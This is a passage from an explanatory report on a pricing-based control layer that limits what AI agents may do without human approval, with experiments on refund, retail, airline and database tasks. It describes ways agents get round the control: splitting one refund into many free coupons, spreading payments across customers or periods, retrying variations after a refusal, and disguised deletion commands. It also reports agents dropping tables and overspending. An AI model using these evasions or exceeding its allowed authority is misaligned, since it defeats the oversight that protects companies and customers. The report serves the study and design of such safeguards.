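The price of a refund is the amount by which it raises Φ. A first refund of $500 costs 1.5 · 450 = 675. With a reserve of 500, the program prepares a draft and waits for a person to approve it. With a reserve of 1,000, it pays the refund and has 325 left. A second $500 refund to the same customer would cost 750, because the first one used up the free $50. That is more than the remaining 325, so the program would turn the refund into a draft.

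### The authority frontier

Chen measures the design by its authority frontier, the share of proposed actions that the program releases at each level of reserve. The share is usually weighted by each action's class and amount, so a flight booking counts for more than a change of address.

Chen measured the frontier in four environments. The database environment had 360 recorded runs, in which three models attempted four cleanup and repair tasks. The refund environment was a simulator with five scripted customer-service cases. The other two used 30 retail runs and 30 airline runs that GPT-4o had produced for τ-bench. Chen replayed the same proposals with different reserves, so the agents could not react to a refusal.

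| Environment | Average price of all proposals in a run | Reserve that releases 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 520 | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retail | 400 | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline | 1,032 | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database | 9,602 | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

The reserve needed to release half the authority ranges from 289 to 6,457, a factor of 22. (Chen also writes that the database runs never reached 50% within the reserves tested, but the same passage gives a maximum of 55%, so 6,457 is probably right.)

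Chen attributes the range to how irreversible the worst actions are in each environment. That is plausible, but most of the range comes directly from the prices, since the total price of the proposals in an average run is 18 times as high for the database as for the refund simulator. Releasing half the authority required 56% of the average total price for refunds and 67% for the database, a much smaller difference. A company would have to measure its own frontier, because these figures depend on Chen's tasks and loss estimates.

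The frontier is most useful for finding sudden jumps. In the database runs with a reserve of 6,250, agents dropped no tables and the average loss was $227. When the reserve was 4% higher, at 6,500, agents dropped a table in 53% of the runs and the average loss more than quadrupled to $947, not far below the $1,075 without any control.

The refund simulator gives some evidence that pricing works better than a fixed limit on each action. The fixed limit released 75% of the authority, with an average loss of $287. A reserve of 700 released 77%, with a loss of $147. Five scripted cases are too few to estimate the size of the advantage elsewhere.

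### What the agents did after a refusal

Chen also ran a live trial in which three models worked on a real database through the interface. The models had to retire a table that looked unused and, in a separate task, clean up rows marked as out of date, where a wrong choice was a harmful but reversible edit. Chen ran each combination of model, task and setting five times, for 150 runs in total.

With a reserve of 500, the program prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs. Without it, the average losses were $1,350 and $700. This confirms that the agents could not get around the program in these tasks, but it is only a weak test of the pricing. The harmful actions were priced at more than 5,000 units each, so a simple ban would have had the same result.

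The models differed more in what they did next. Chen counted how many further priced actions each model proposed after its first refusal.

| Model | Further proposals, table task | Further proposals, row task | Dropped the table with a reserve of 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.0 | 2.4 | 5 of 5 runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2 of 5 runs |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 | 1.2 | 5 of 5 runs |

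The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other. With only five runs per cell, some of the differences could be due to chance. The count also includes any priced proposal, so a model that switched to a smaller, more sensible edit would score the same as one that tried to drop the table again.

A refusal takes nothing from the reserve, so the agent can still keep trying variations until the program prices one too low. Repeated proposals also make work for people. In a version that refers refused deletions to a person, the models produced 1.8 to 3.0 referrals per run on the table task. A company with a hundred such runs a day would receive 180 to 300 referrals daily.

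### Ten small payments instead of one large one

Small payments are free, so an agent could replace one large refund with many small ones. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes the same weakness in its own limit on what customer-service agents may do without human approval.

Chen's first version failed in this way. With a reserve of 500, the program blocked a $500 refund priced at 675 but allowed ten $50 coupons at a price of zero, so the agent could still give away $500.

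The formula for Φ corrects the price by using a running total. The first coupon is free and each of the other nine costs 75, for a total of 675, the same as the single refund. Chen proves that the total price is the same however an agent splits a payment. Each price is the increase in Φ from one running total to the next, so when the prices are added, the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last remain.

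Charging the same price is not enough to stop the split. With a reserve of 500, the agent could still hand out seven coupons, worth $350, before the eighth exceeded what was left of the reserve. Chen therefore added a rule that the program must price the whole set before allowing any part of it, which blocked all ten coupons in the test. But the rule works only if the program can identify the coupons as a set. If an agent proposes them one at a time, the program cannot detect that more will follow, and the first seven go through.

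The larger gap is that the running total covers only one customer of one merchant within a rolling period. An agent that pays $50 each to 400 different customers stays within the free allowance every time, so it can pay out $20,000 without using any of the reserve. It can also pay the same customer again once the period has passed. Chen's test kept the total in the program's memory for a fixed period, so it did not cover a restart or the rolling period.

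Chen acknowledges that an agent can still split payments across sessions, companies or other agents unless the operator draws a wide enough boundary around the payments it totals together. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes combining the totals of all accounts under common control. In its example, the insurer charges nothing for ten $100 refunds made through ten separate accounts, because each account has a free allowance of $100. When the insurer combines the accounts and charges 50% from the first dollar, the charge is $500, and dividing the money differently cannot reduce it.

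The proof assumes that someone can verify which accounts belong together, and Chen has not tested the rule in a running system. The proof also concerns what a company owes its insurer. An insurer that adds up the accounts afterwards can collect the right charge, but the refunds will already have gone out. To stop those refunds, the program would have to use the combined total when it binds each payment.

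Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe the interface as reserving money for a single run, which fits Chen's experiments, but the design also allows several agents to share one reserve. If a shop kept one total for all its customers, with the same formula and a reserve of 3,000, its agents could pay out $2,050, or 41 refunds of $50. A busy shop would soon run out, so it would need a rate lower than 1.5, based on how many of its refunds turn out to be mistakes.

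These choices determine whether the interface would have stopped the accounting agent that spent $50,000 on calls at about $3.30 each. If the program had treated each call as a small payment, the first version would have charged nothing for the calls. The revised version, with a single total for the whole job and a reserve of 500, would have stopped the agent after 116 calls, or about $383. But if the tool's description had listed the calls as reading data, neither version would have charged for them. Chen's design has a separate budget for reading, but it is meant to protect privacy and does not limit costs.

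### When the class or the substitute is wrong

The program can choose the right price and substitute only if it classifies the action correctly. Chen tested a deletion disguised as an archiving command, and the program priced it correctly because it classified the command by its effect instead of its name. Commands sent through a raw database tool were harder to classify. The first version treated a command to drop a table as an outside commitment, priced it at 230 instead of 1,000, and carried it out. The revised version recognizes the commands in the test, but not every way of writing such commands. It would be safer not to give an agent such a general tool.

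Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the circumstances. In He and Yu's example, the deleted folder held the only backups, so a tool description that marks all folder deletions as reversible would misclassify that deletion and probably set its price too low.

A substitute that is harmless by itself can still do harm partway through a job. Suppose an agent changes a customer's flight by cancelling the old booking and then making a new one. If the reserve covers the cancellation but not the new booking, the customer has no flight until someone answers the referral. The program could avoid this by pricing both steps before it allows the first, as it does with a set of coupons. Chen also points out that some actions have no safer alternative, so the program can only refuse them.

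The guarantee does not cover harm from the substitutes. The price measures how much worse the action could be than its substitute, so if a customer leaves because a refund sat in a queue for a week, that loss does not count against the reserve. Chen's refund simulator penalizes turning down legitimate requests, so a program that blocks everything cannot get a perfect score. A company should also account for the harm of turning down legitimate requests when it chooses its reserve.

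Drafts and referrals also need a person to respond. A draft refund can wait, but a referral pauses the agent, possibly in the middle of a job. In Chen's live trial, the program counted referrals, and the recorded retail and airline runs could not show what would have happened after a referral. The results therefore do not show how well the system works when people are slow or careless.

Reviewing 200 drafts a day, at two minutes each, would take one employee almost seven hours. A company without that much staff time could raise the cap or the reserve, after working out how much more it might lose. If it does neither, its employees may start approving drafts within seconds, as Morgan Stanley's did with flagged orders.
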